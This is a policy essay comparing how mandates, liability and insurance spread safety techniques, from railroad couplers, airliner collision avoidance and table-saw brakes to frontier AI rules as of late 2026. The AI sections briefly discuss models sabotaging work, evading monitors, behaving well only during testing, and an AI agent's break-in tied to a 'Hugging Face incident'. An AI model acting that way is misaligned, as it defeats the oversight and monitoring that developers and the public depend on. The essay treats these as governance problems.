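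Usselman's reply is convincing about motives, but Fishlow could still be right that waiting cost the companies little. A productivity calculation also omits most of the harm to brakemen, who seldom received much compensation. A delay that killed workers but cost the railroads little would be a reason for a mandate.

### The Safety Appliance Act of 1893

*An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* became U.S. law on 2 March 1893. From 1 January 1898, every train in interstate traffic needed enough power-braked cars for the engineer to control its speed without hand brakes. Every car needed couplers that joined on impact and that workers could release without stepping between the cars. The law required these results without naming a design, so a better coupler could also comply.

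Couplers join reliably only if they are at about the same height, so the law gave the American Railway Association, an industry group, 90 days to propose a standard height. If the association failed, the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, had to set one itself. The commission adopted the association's proposal that June, three months after the law passed.

The law also gave railroads a new reason to fit brakes early. Once a company had fitted enough to comply, it could refuse other lines' cars if they lacked them, so slower companies risked having their cars turned away.

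Installation took longer than Congress had planned. A depression began in 1893, and the railroads said they couldn't afford to buy new brakes or take cars out of service. The law let the commission extend the deadline for good cause, and the commission extended it to August 1900. The penalty was 100 dollars for each violation, and federal attorneys had to sue to collect it.

The requirement for brakes was weaker than the one for couplers, because a "sufficient number" of cars with brakes could be far fewer than all of them. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*, a second law in 1903 required brakes on at least half the cars in a train. The commission raised this minimum to 75 percent in 1905 and to 85 percent in 1910, seventeen years after the first law, whereas couplers had a response time of about seven years.

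Aldrich gives the following death rates for trainmen, per thousand employed:

| Cause of death | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling cars | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Braking (falls from cars and blows from overhead structures) | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| All causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

The first coupling figure may actually be from 1893. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) lists 310 coupling deaths among 179,636 trainmen for that year, which is the same rate.

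Coupling deaths fell by more than half, but some of that fall came before most cars had the new equipment. They dropped from 310 to 181 between 1893 and 1894, probably largely because the depression had reduced rail traffic. The total death rate rose again after 1895 even though coupling and braking became safer, so other dangers must have grown as traffic recovered.

Injuries around the final deadline are better evidence that the law worked. In McDonald's figures, coupling injuries fell from 28 per thousand trainmen in 1899 to 11 in 1901, while the railroads were hiring. Coupling deaths among British trainmen, whom the American law did not cover, fell by only about a fifth over the period in Aldrich's table.

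### Collision avoidance in airliners

In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and airlines began to look for a device that would warn crews of other aircraft. The American deadline for carrying one was the end of 1993, 37 years later, but for most of that time no workable device existed.

By the 1970s manufacturers had built several collision-avoidance systems. According to GAO's *Air Safety*, a 1988 report by Congress's auditors, their most serious defect was that each detected only aircraft carrying the same system, and no aircraft did. The FAA concluded that they would be of little use without a federal mandate. This was the freight-car problem again, but the FAA avoided it by changing the technique. Its own design detected transponders, the radio devices that answer air traffic control radar, which more than 100,000 aircraft already carried.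 An airline that bought this system would have some protection at once, whatever other airlines did.

The FAA chose its own design in 1976, but making it work in crowded airspace took years. The version that airlines installed, TCAS II, tells pilots to climb or descend and coordinates with the other aircraft so that the two don't dodge in the same direction. In the Los Angeles Times' *Collision-Avoidance Gear* (1986), members of Congress blame the delay on inaction by the FAA and an industry that didn't want to pay. An airline association official blames the government for holding back research money, and FAA engineers insist that the problem was simply hard.

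An airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Less than three weeks later, the FAA abandoned the voluntary approach it had followed since 1981 and announced that it would make the collision-avoidance system TCAS compulsory. In December 1987, Congress passed a law requiring every airliner with more than 30 passenger seats to have TCAS II by 30 December 1991 in order to fly in American airspace.

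The standard was well advanced by then. A joint committee of government and industry had published the first version in 1983, and the FAA adopted a revised one in October 1988. *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* explains that such a standard sets minimum performance and leaves the design to manufacturers. Certification was harder, because the FAA also had to approve the changes to each type of aircraft. United Airlines flew six types but expected to need about 14 approvals, since aircraft of the same type often differed inside.

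About half of the 70 comments on the FAA's proposed rule raised concerns about the schedule, but the agency could not change a date that Congress had set. A Senate subcommittee then asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology, to look into the schedule. The office published its report, *Safer Skies with TCAS*, in 1989.

Its chapter on installation, *Implementing TCAS*, describes the work needed to meet the mandate. Each aircraft would need 500 to 1,000 hours of labour, and the airlines would have to find about 1,000 extra technicians when experienced ones were already scarce. The natural time to install the equipment was during a large jet's long overhaul, which happened about once every four years. Because the deadline was only about two years away, airlines would have to take roughly half the fleet out of service just for the installation. They also had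 a reason to delay delivery of the equipment as long as possible, since the design might still change. The share of the fleet with TCAS II could therefore jump from under 10 percent to over 80 percent in a single year.

That was a safety problem as well as an expense. No more than two airliners with the system had ever flown at the same time, so nobody knew how pilots and controllers would behave when hundreds did. In the worst case, the airlines would equip every aircraft and then discover a fault that required major changes to all of them. The report recommended fitting 15 to 30 percent of the fleet early, studying the results and giving the airlines longer to finish. It did not suggest dropping the deadline, on the grounds that airlines would probably still need legal pressure.

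Congress largely agreed, and *Public Law 101-236* (1989) allowed up to two more years to install TCAS II and ordered a one-year evaluation of the system in use. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment Requirements and TCAS II Implementation Schedule* (1990) set out the new schedule. Airlines with more than 30 covered aircraft had to equip 20 percent of them by the end of 1990. All American airlines had to reach 50 percent by the end of 1991 and 100 percent by the end of 1993. Two commenters wanted to exempt more of the smaller airlines from the early deadlines, but the FAA refused because competitors would have borne costs that the exempt airlines avoided. In 1993, after further trials, engineers revised the software to reduce needless alerts.

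An airline first flew a prototype in regular service in November 1981, with its displays hidden from the pilots. The waiting time from that trial to the 1987 law was about six years, and the response time was about another six. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2001), pilots reported 454 near mid-air collisions in 1990 and 194 in 1996. Pilots may have reported more diligently in one year than the other, so it is uncertain how much the system contributed to this fall.

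The mandate also did not cover cargo planes, because it defined large aircraft by their number of passenger seats. There were about 375 cargo planes in 1987 and about 1,150 by 2001, when the FAA proposed to include them.

### Positive Train Control

Positive Train Control uses radio links and computers to stop a train if the crew misses a signal or goes too fast. A 1920 law already let the federal regulator order railroads to install automatic train control, and accident investigators repeatedly recommended it after a head-on collision at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. But for decades the government did not require it nationally, largely because the expected costs far exceeded the expected benefits.

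On 12 September 2008 a commuter train ran through a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law about a month later. It required the major freight railroads, Amtrak and commuter railroads to install positive train control on many main routes by the end of 2015 (GAO, *Positive Train Control*, 2013).

Congress had set this date before manufacturers had the parts ready. In 2013 GAO found that the servers meant to carry vital information between locomotives and trackside signals were still under development. The Federal Communications Commission also stopped railroads from putting up thousands of poles for radio antennas until it had reviewed the poles' effect on historic and tribal sites, as another federal law required.

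By September 2015 about two-thirds of the railroads needed another one to five years to finish installing the system, according to Transport Topics' *GAO Urges Congress to Allow Rail-Safety Deadline Extension*. An Amtrak derailment in Philadelphia had killed eight people that May, and safety experts said the system would have prevented it. The crash stalled attempts in Congress to extend the deadline, METRO Magazine's *GAO* (2015) reports. But it could not speed up installation. The railroads warned that they would have to stop traffic on major routes if the deadline stood, and Congress extended it in October.

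The new deadline was the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed the equipment and met other conditions. At a hearing of the U.S. Senate (2018), a senator cited a GAO finding that 7 to 19 commuter railroads might not qualify for the extra time. Fleming (2019), in *Positive Train Control*, told senators that the last big task was to make different companies' systems work together. A locomotive had to work with the system on any line it used, much as a freight car in the 1880s had needed brakes that matched its neighbours'.

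On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 required route miles. The response time of twelve years was the longest for these three American mandates.

In all three cases the industry missed the original deadline but eventually finished the work. The 1990 schedule for TCAS II was better than the other two because it set interim targets for the airlines and let the regulator learn from the first aircraft equipped. The original deadline for Positive Train Control had no such steps. As it approached, the only serious sanction was to shut down much of the railway network, and the railroads knew that Congress would not do that.

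### What AI law requires in December 2026

Most rules for frontier AI developers require them to disclose information or let someone examine their work. The rules rarely require a specific safety technique.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Disclosure |
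| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Disclosure, and annual audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction and disclosure |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Government access to models before release |
| US export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Models back on 1 July | Withdrawal of two models |
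| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary, with a first deadline of 31 December | Audits and internal controls |

SB 53's main duties apply to large frontier developers, which must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The framework is a policy listing the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they apply. The law also protects whistleblowers. It doesn't prescribe a particular safeguard, but a developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A technique can therefore become compulsory for a company that has publicly promised to use it.

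New York's law is similar but has a stricter reporting deadline. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law covers.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028, which gives auditors some time to prepare. Their value will depend on the standard auditors use. If auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework, a company with modest promises could pass easily.

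The EU's rules come closest to requiring safety techniques. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to test them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and reduce risks that could affect society as a whole. They must also secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply, and developers that don't follow it have to show the regulator that they comply by other means.

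The Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, depended on technical standards that were not ready in time. The EU has now postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

Federal action in the United States has been less orderly. The June executive order set up a voluntary framework that lets the government examine leading models for up to 30 days before release, and it stated that this was not a licence. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result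 is licensing in practice.

If so, it is licensing without a public standard. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. The power to block a release gives a government far more influence than a $1 million fine does. But a developer can't install a safeguard to satisfy a test it hasn't seen, and its rivals can't learn from the decision.

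The six companies that signed the White House Accord are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, but minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027 (Reuters, December 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors may therefore start work before anyone has agreed what they should check. For the railroads in 1893, the order was reversed. They got a height standard within months and had almost five years to install the couplers.

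American legislators have tried to require a technique before. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely and to undergo annual audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The "kill switch" bill that followed the Hugging Face incident is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, but Congress has not passed it.

### Whether disclosure can spread scalable oversight

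A developer can comply with a disclosure law by describing weak practices accurately. If it has no good way to check work that people can't judge unaided, it can say so or describe the checks it already has. The threat of a fine for breaking a framework may encourage vague promises, because a company that commits to an experimental method takes a legal risk that more cautious competitors avoid.

Incident reports can miss subtle mistakes that an AI system makes in research its supervisors can't follow. The supervisors may never find out about these mistakes, so they have nothing to report, whereas everyone could see what had happened when a coupler crushed a brakeman. A developer with worse oversight may notice fewer of these incidents.

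Still, disclosure has led to adoption before. The federal accident statistics of 1889 and 1890 helped the campaign for the 1893 law. SB 53 could have a similar effect on AI. It requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they manage the risks of using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Regulators, journalists and employees can compare the answers, and a company without a convincing one may be embarrassed into doing more. Whistleblower protections make it riskier to publish an answer that staff know is false.

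The European rules could have a more direct effect because they require evaluations that reflect the state of the art. The duty can therefore grow stricter as methods improve, without a new law. If someone showed that debate or another form of scalable oversight worked on real tasks, developers would find it harder to defend using an older method.

The main uncertainty is whether disclosures will be comparable. The railroad statistics counted deaths and injuries among a known number of workers. Safety frameworks are long documents in which each company chooses its own terms and thresholds, and readers may struggle to tell whether a well-written paragraph describes a serious safeguard. A disclosure rule would do more for scalable oversight if it required every developer to run the same test and publish the result.

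### What a stronger rule could require

A stronger federal law has become more plausible since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) considers it much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature. Legislators would also have to decide what to put in it.

Monitoring is the easiest technique to mandate. Like the coupler law, a rule could specify a result. A developer's monitor would have to catch a certain share of planted sabotage without too many false alarms, and someone would have to be able to stop the agent within a fixed time. Developers already test their monitors this way, and OpenAI has a 30-minute limit for dealing with severe alerts. An outside body would have to write the test cases and keep them secret so that companies couldn't tune their monitors to pass.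 Even then, planted sabotage may be easier to spot than real sabotage, especially when the saboteur is a model that knows how monitors work.

For audits, a law could refer to the levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose, starting with the second and leaving the higher ones until auditors know how to reach them.

Scalable oversight has no comparable standard. The obvious test would be to give reviewers work too hard for them to check alone, containing errors known only to the examiners, and measure how many more errors they find with an oversight method's help. Researchers can run this test fairly well in mathematics and programming, where there is often a clear right answer. Nobody has established what score would be good enough for a developer that uses AI to do open-ended research, or whether the score would remain valid if a model were trying to deceive the reviewers.

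Requiring a specific method now would therefore be premature. If Congress had ordered air brakes for every freight train in 1885, the railroads would have had to install a version that made the rear cars of long trains run into the cars ahead. A law could instead require developers to take the test and publish their scores, then set a minimum once the scores were meaningful. The railroad regulator took a similar approach to brakes, raising the required share in steps.

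Once a standard existed, installation could be quick, because most AI safeguards are software, whereas airlines needed hangars and about a thousand extra technicians to fit TCAS II. OpenAI took about five weeks after the Hugging Face incident to require reasoning monitors on its more capable models. Installing a proven AI technique under a mandate might take months, compared with seven years for the railroads, so developing the standard would probably take most of the time.

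## Liability: making the firm pay for the harm

A mandate requires someone to decide in advance what firms must achieve. Liability leaves that decision to the firm but makes it pay when its product or activity hurts someone. In principle this suits new technology well, because a firm usually knows more than a legislature about what could go wrong and what a safeguard would cost. The firm should adopt a technique voluntarily once the technique costs less than the damages it expects to avoid.

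### The Hand formula and firms that cannot pay

Accident law mostly uses one of two rules. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so courts need a way to decide what was reasonable. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a simple test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947).

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat. But the man in charge of the barge had left 21 hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the loss if it happens (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits those precautions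 is negligent if B is less than P times L. On this reasoning, the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during the working day.

Suppose a safety device costs $1,500 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100,000 accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. It reduces the expected yearly loss by 2 percent of $100,000, or $2,000, which is more than the device costs, so a firm that does without it is negligent. A firm that has to pay for its accidents will want the device anyway.

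The result changes if the firm can't pay for the accident. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, since they can't lose more than they have. For the same $1,500 device, the incentives are:

| Firm's assets | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Does the firm buy the device? |
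|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | Yes |
| $60,000 | $1,200 | $1,800 | Only under negligence |
| $30,000 | $600 | $900 | No |

The saving is larger under negligence because a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing even if an accident happens, so it avoids the whole 3 percent risk of paying. Shavell concludes that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence, though it doesn't disappear. Limited assets can also make a firm too willing to start a dangerous activity. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

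### Industry custom as a defence

Courts seldom have good figures for the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of harm (P) and the size of the loss (L), so they may look at what other firms do instead. But Hand (1932) held in *The T.J. Hooper* that following custom is not a complete defence. If it were, an industry could avoid liability for lacking a device as long as no firm adopted it.

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, ran into a gale the next day and each lost a barge. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day, and four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of that morning's forecast. The masters of the *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had their own radios aboard, but the sets didn't work. The tugs' owner had not supplied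 any, and only one company on the coast did.

Hand held the tugs liable anyway. He reasoned that a suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". In theory, then, a court can make a firm pay for lacking a technique that most of its competitors also lack.

The ruling may have less effect in practice. Hand noted that some tugs had radios and others did not, which made the case easier than one in which no firm had adopted the device. *Torts and Innovation* argues that courts still rely on custom when they judge negligence, defective products and medical malpractice. This favours firms that use conventional technology over firms that try something new. A manufacturer that replaces a standard part with a safer but unfamiliar one may find it harder to defend itself if the new part fails.

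### Workers' compensation

The largest test of liability took place in American workplaces. Around 1900, an injured worker had to sue for compensation, and the employer could usually win by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, that a fellow employee had caused the accident, or that the worker was partly to blame. Aldrich reports that only about half of fatal accidents led to any payment, which averaged about half a year's pay.

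In 1908 Congress sharply limited these defences for railroads in interstate commerce. A worker's death that had cost a railroad perhaps $200 now cost about $2,000. New York passed the first state workers' compensation law in 1910, and 44 states passed such laws between 1911 and 1921. These laws required employers to pay a fixed amount for every injury, whoever was at fault.

Large companies responded with measures they could have taken earlier. They put guards on machines, required hard hats and safety glasses, and set up safety departments run by engineers. In 1913 they founded the National Safety Council to share information. Machinery manufacturers also began to design safer models. In steelmaking, injuries fell from 44.1 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 11.7 in 1937–39, and deaths fell from 0.40 to 0.13.

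Compensation was not the only reason injuries fell. Workers changed jobs less often, so fewer of them were new and inexperienced. Electric power improved factory lighting and made it less dangerous to transmit power to machines. The steel figures also begin when compensation laws were already being introduced, so they don't show whether injuries were falling before then.

The new laws had little effect on small firms. Insurers charged these firms much the same premium whatever their accident record, so a safer workshop saved them almost nothing. This fits the theory that a firm responds only when its costs depend on its own accidents, though small firms may also have lacked the money or staff for safety work.

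Economists have tried to separate the effect of the compensation laws from that of other changes. James Chelius found in 1976 that deaths from machinery fell after states replaced negligence suits with compensation. But Price Fishback, in *Liability Rules and Accident Prevention in the Workplace* (1987), found that death rates in coal mining rose. Miners worked in separate rooms with little supervision, and most were paid by the ton. Their employers couldn't cheaply make them more careful, while better compensation reduced the money a miner stood to lose by taking a risk.

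Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi studied a later period in *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* (1990), comparing workers in states with different benefit levels. They estimated that without workers' compensation, American job fatality rates would be as much as a third higher. The exact figure is uncertain because states with generous benefits may also differ in other ways that affect safety. The estimate still suggests a large effect, though one much smaller than the fall of nearly three-quarters in steel injuries.

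### The table-saw brake

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes the wood into it by hand. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a physicist and patent lawyer, developed a brake called SawStop, which runs a small electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, so the signal changes when a finger touches the blade. A spring then pushes an aluminium block into the teeth, and the blade stops within a few milliseconds and drops below the table. The user usually gets only a small cut.

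Gass showed the brake to several major manufacturers, including Ryobi in 2000. None adopted it, so he founded his own company, which began selling its first saw in 2004, according to the Sun Journal.

In April 2005 Carlos Osorio, a floor installer, severely injured his hand on a Ryobi saw that his employer had bought for $179. He sued, arguing that the saw was defective because it had no such brake. Gass testified that the brake would add less than $150 to the price. Ryobi replied that it would make a cheap, portable saw heavier and much more expensive, and that wet wood could trigger it by mistake. The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million but found him 35 percent at fault. The appeals court upheld the verdict in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (Torruella, 2011) because the jury was entitled to weigh the extra cost and weight against the danger.

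The case for the brake looks strong under the Hand formula. *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposal from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), estimates that emergency departments treated 26,500 blade injuries in 2017, about 2,800 of them amputations. The agency estimated that requiring this kind of protection would bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. Yet the major manufacturers did not quickly add brakes to their saws after *Osorio*.

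One likely reason is that manufacturers bore only a small part of the harm. At $150 a saw, Osorio's award would have paid for brakes on 10,000 saws. A company that sold 200,000 saws a year would have had to lose about twenty such cases every year before adding the brake saved it money. Most injured users never sue, and those who do have to explain why they put a hand near a blade they knew was dangerous. The appeals court had also decided only that a jury could find this saw defective. Another jury could disagree, so a manufacturer could keep selling the same saw and fight each case separately.

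Osorio's lawyers suggested another reason, a shared understanding among the manufacturers. If one of them adopted the brake, injured customers of the others could point to it as proof that a safer saw was practical. Each company's refusal therefore protected the rest. The appeals court didn't have to decide whether this allegation was true, but liability does have this weakness when courts pay attention to industry custom.

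Patents were a further obstacle. Bosch developed a saw with its own injury-reducing system, but SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which found that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents and barred it from importing the saws in January 2017. A company that feared lawsuits therefore had to buy a licence from SawStop or invent something different enough.

In April 2003, SawStop's founders had also asked for a federal rule. The CPSC took until 2011 to begin work on one and until 2017 to propose it. The rule would have required a saw to cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe that approached the blade at one metre per second. A voluntary standard had required better blade guards on new saws since 2010, but the CPSC found no fall in injuries.

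The CPSC withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). It has since described the withdrawal as preventing a monopoly, because the rule would have mandated a single patented technology. This objection still had some force, but it had weakened because some of SawStop's patents had expired, and in 2024 the company offered to share a remaining key patent if the rule passed, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. The same article mentions rival systems from Altendorf and Felder, but these are on sliding-table saws, which cost far more than basic table saws. More than twenty years after the first SawStop went on sale, neither lawsuits nor regulators have made the brake standard.

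### When liability discourages useful technology

Liability can also make firms abandon products that help people. In the 1980s, Vitek sold jaw implants containing Teflon, and many failed. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a tiny amount of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases, but defending them cost far more than the business was worth. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants.

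In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that after suppliers' legal risk rose, patenting of medical implants fell by roughly a third compared with patenting of other medical devices. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall significantly, so the harm was to companies further down the supply chain, which could no longer get materials easily. Congress gave suppliers some protection in 1998. Patent counts don't measure how many patients went without a better implant, but the study is good evidence that a lawsuit against one firm can hold back others.

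Viscusi argues in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that liability can push a firm that isn't safe enough towards the right level of safety, but that flaws in the courts and biases in jurors' judgement also do harm.

A government could also penalise a firm for falling behind its competitors on safety, without waiting for each victim to sue. Ayres and Kapczynski (2015), in *Appendix to Innovation Sticks*, calculated such penalties for car manufacturers. They compared manufacturers' rates of fatal crashes between 2000 and 2011, adjusted for region, and charged $7.4 million for each death above the median rate. Mitsubishi would have owed about $4,600 for each car it sold and Kia about $2,200, while nineteen manufacturers would have owed nothing. They regard these figures as upper limits and suggest phasing in any penalty. A manufacturer could reduce its penalty with any technique that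 worked, so the government wouldn't have to choose one.

The adjustments don't account for the age or habits of the drivers, so the maker of a brand popular with reckless drivers would pay too much. The blog post *Innovation Sticks* (2014) acknowledges that a penalty can't repay a firm for the cost of its research. A penalty also works only if the firm believes the government will collect it. In 1990 California threatened to fine carmakers $5,000 for each electric car they fell short of a quota. Patents for electric-vehicle technology rose sharply, but in 1996 the state suspended its first deadlines because batteries were not improving fast enough.

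### Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users

So far, liability has most clearly affected how AI companies treat young people who use chatbots. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, which offers conversations with artificial characters, and Google, which had close ties to the company. Character.AI announced new safety measures the same day, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his death, and the company introduced parental controls about five weeks later.

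Neither company waited for a verdict before adding safeguards. Regulators, members of Congress and the press were also pressing them, so we can't attribute the safeguards to the lawsuits alone. Still, their response contrasts sharply with that of the table saw makers. Each death drew national attention, and the companies could change their software quickly, without needing a competitor's patent or making a heavier product. They also risked losing far more than the cost of one claim, because a court that treated a chatbot as a defective product would make many other claims possible.

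Safeguards that firms add under pressure from liability may be crude. Banning minors from a service is easier than making it safe for them, and lawsuits do little to show which design works best.

Character.AI also shows that a company can run out of money. Once worth more than $1 billion, it announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported that month. In early December the company said that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to its failure, but what people with unpaid claims recover will depend on how much remains after other creditors have taken their share. Families who also sued Google had a far richer defendant, and both companies agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026.

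The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will make such claims easier. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so someone injured by a defective system does not have to prove that the developer was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

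A developer can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state removes that defence. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses. The EU abandoned its plan for a separate AI Liability Directive in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*).

### Harms larger than a company's assets

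Courts can handle an injury to a user because there is a victim, a known defendant and damages the defendant can usually pay. After a catastrophe, the defendant may be unknown or unable to pay. If attackers used an AI model to release a dangerous virus, investigators might never learn which model they had used. Even if they identified the developer, the damages could exceed everything it owned.

A safeguard that would lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion to society. A developer with $50 billion in assets would save only $50 million in expected damages, so liability alone gives it no reason to spend more than that.

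In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether AI developers could survive a smaller bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Smaller startups probably could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would give them more money after a disaster. Investors have since valued both companies far higher, but a valuation isn't cash and could fall quickly after a catastrophe.

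Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, concludes that overconfidence and the race for market share are bigger problems for the industry than limited assets. In Trout's view, Sam Altman and Elon Musk would probably not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is plausible for a $20 billion accident, but Trout chose that figure because insurers could cover it. For a trillion-dollar disaster, even the largest companies would have too little at stake.

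One proposal is to make AI firms pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that could easily have been much worse. Suppose an AI agent does $1 million of damage, and the same failure had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The court would add $10 million to the award, which is the expected loss from that disaster.

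That probability is hard to estimate. Experts disagree widely about catastrophic AI risk, and a jury would have to put a number on it after hearing about a single incident. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and even this example reaches that limit. The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first and having the same causes as the larger ones.

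A simpler remedy is to require a company to have enough money to pay for harm it might cause before it starts. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2004) considers this remedy alongside compulsory insurance. Both can keep out small firms whose work would have been worthwhile, and insurance can weaken a firm's incentive to take care if the insurer can't observe what the firm does. An asset requirement for frontier AI would also favour the largest technology companies, and no requirement could be high enough to cover the worst cases.

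Since 1957 American law has limited the total liability for a nuclear accident and ensured that money is available up to the limit. Trout favours a similar arrangement for certain AI catastrophes, in which the developer alone would be liable, up to a fixed sum, whether or not it was careless. Victims would know whom to sue and wouldn't have to prove fault. However, Kierans and colleagues point out that the damage can exceed the limit. The developer would have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that sum.

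On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a suit in San Francisco that avoids the problem of payment because it doesn't seek damages. According to Claims Journal's report that month, they want a court to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings about the danger. A win would be more like a ban than a price on harm, and it wouldn't establish which safeguards would be good enough. A judge may also be reluctant to settle a question this large before Congress does.

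### Which AI safeguards courts could encourage

Liability could work for monitoring much as it did for the tugs. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already have some legal force in the United States, because a court can treat them as evidence of reasonable care. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of how they monitor their AI agents. If another developer ran agents without a monitor and one broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could cite those accounts as proof that monitoring was practical. OpenAI's finding that its monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in would help show that monitoring was worth the cost.

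Testing is harder for courts to encourage. A company may avoid looking for a danger so that nobody can later accuse it of having known. American courts partly address this by treating a manufacturer as if it knew whatever reasonable tests would have revealed. But Ayres and Kapczynski point out that an injured person often has to prove that the product caused the harm, and the proof may require the research that the company never did.

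One proposal would reverse the burden of proof for companies that skip a minimum set of tests, so that they would have to show their product did not cause the harm. For AI, this would reward developers for testing models thoroughly before release, and an outside body could set the minimum so that judges didn't have to. But a company might run only the required tests and ignore dangers they don't cover, such as a model that behaves well only during testing.

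Negligence law still does little to make developers adopt scalable oversight. A court can fault a tug owner for not buying a radio that worked, but it can't easily fault a developer for not using a method that nobody has shown to work on open-ended tasks. Strict liability would at least give the developer a reason to look for a method that works, because the developer would have to pay for the harm even if no better method existed. That incentive would still be limited to what the developer could afford to lose.

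## Insurance: when premiums and policy conditions spread a technique

A firm pays liability damages only after an accident, and it can't pay more than it owns. Insurance charges a premium every year, which a firm may be able to afford even if it could never pay for a disaster. If the premium depends on the firm's safeguards, the firm has a reason to install them before an accident. An insurer may also know better than its clients which safeguards work, because it sees the losses of many similar firms.

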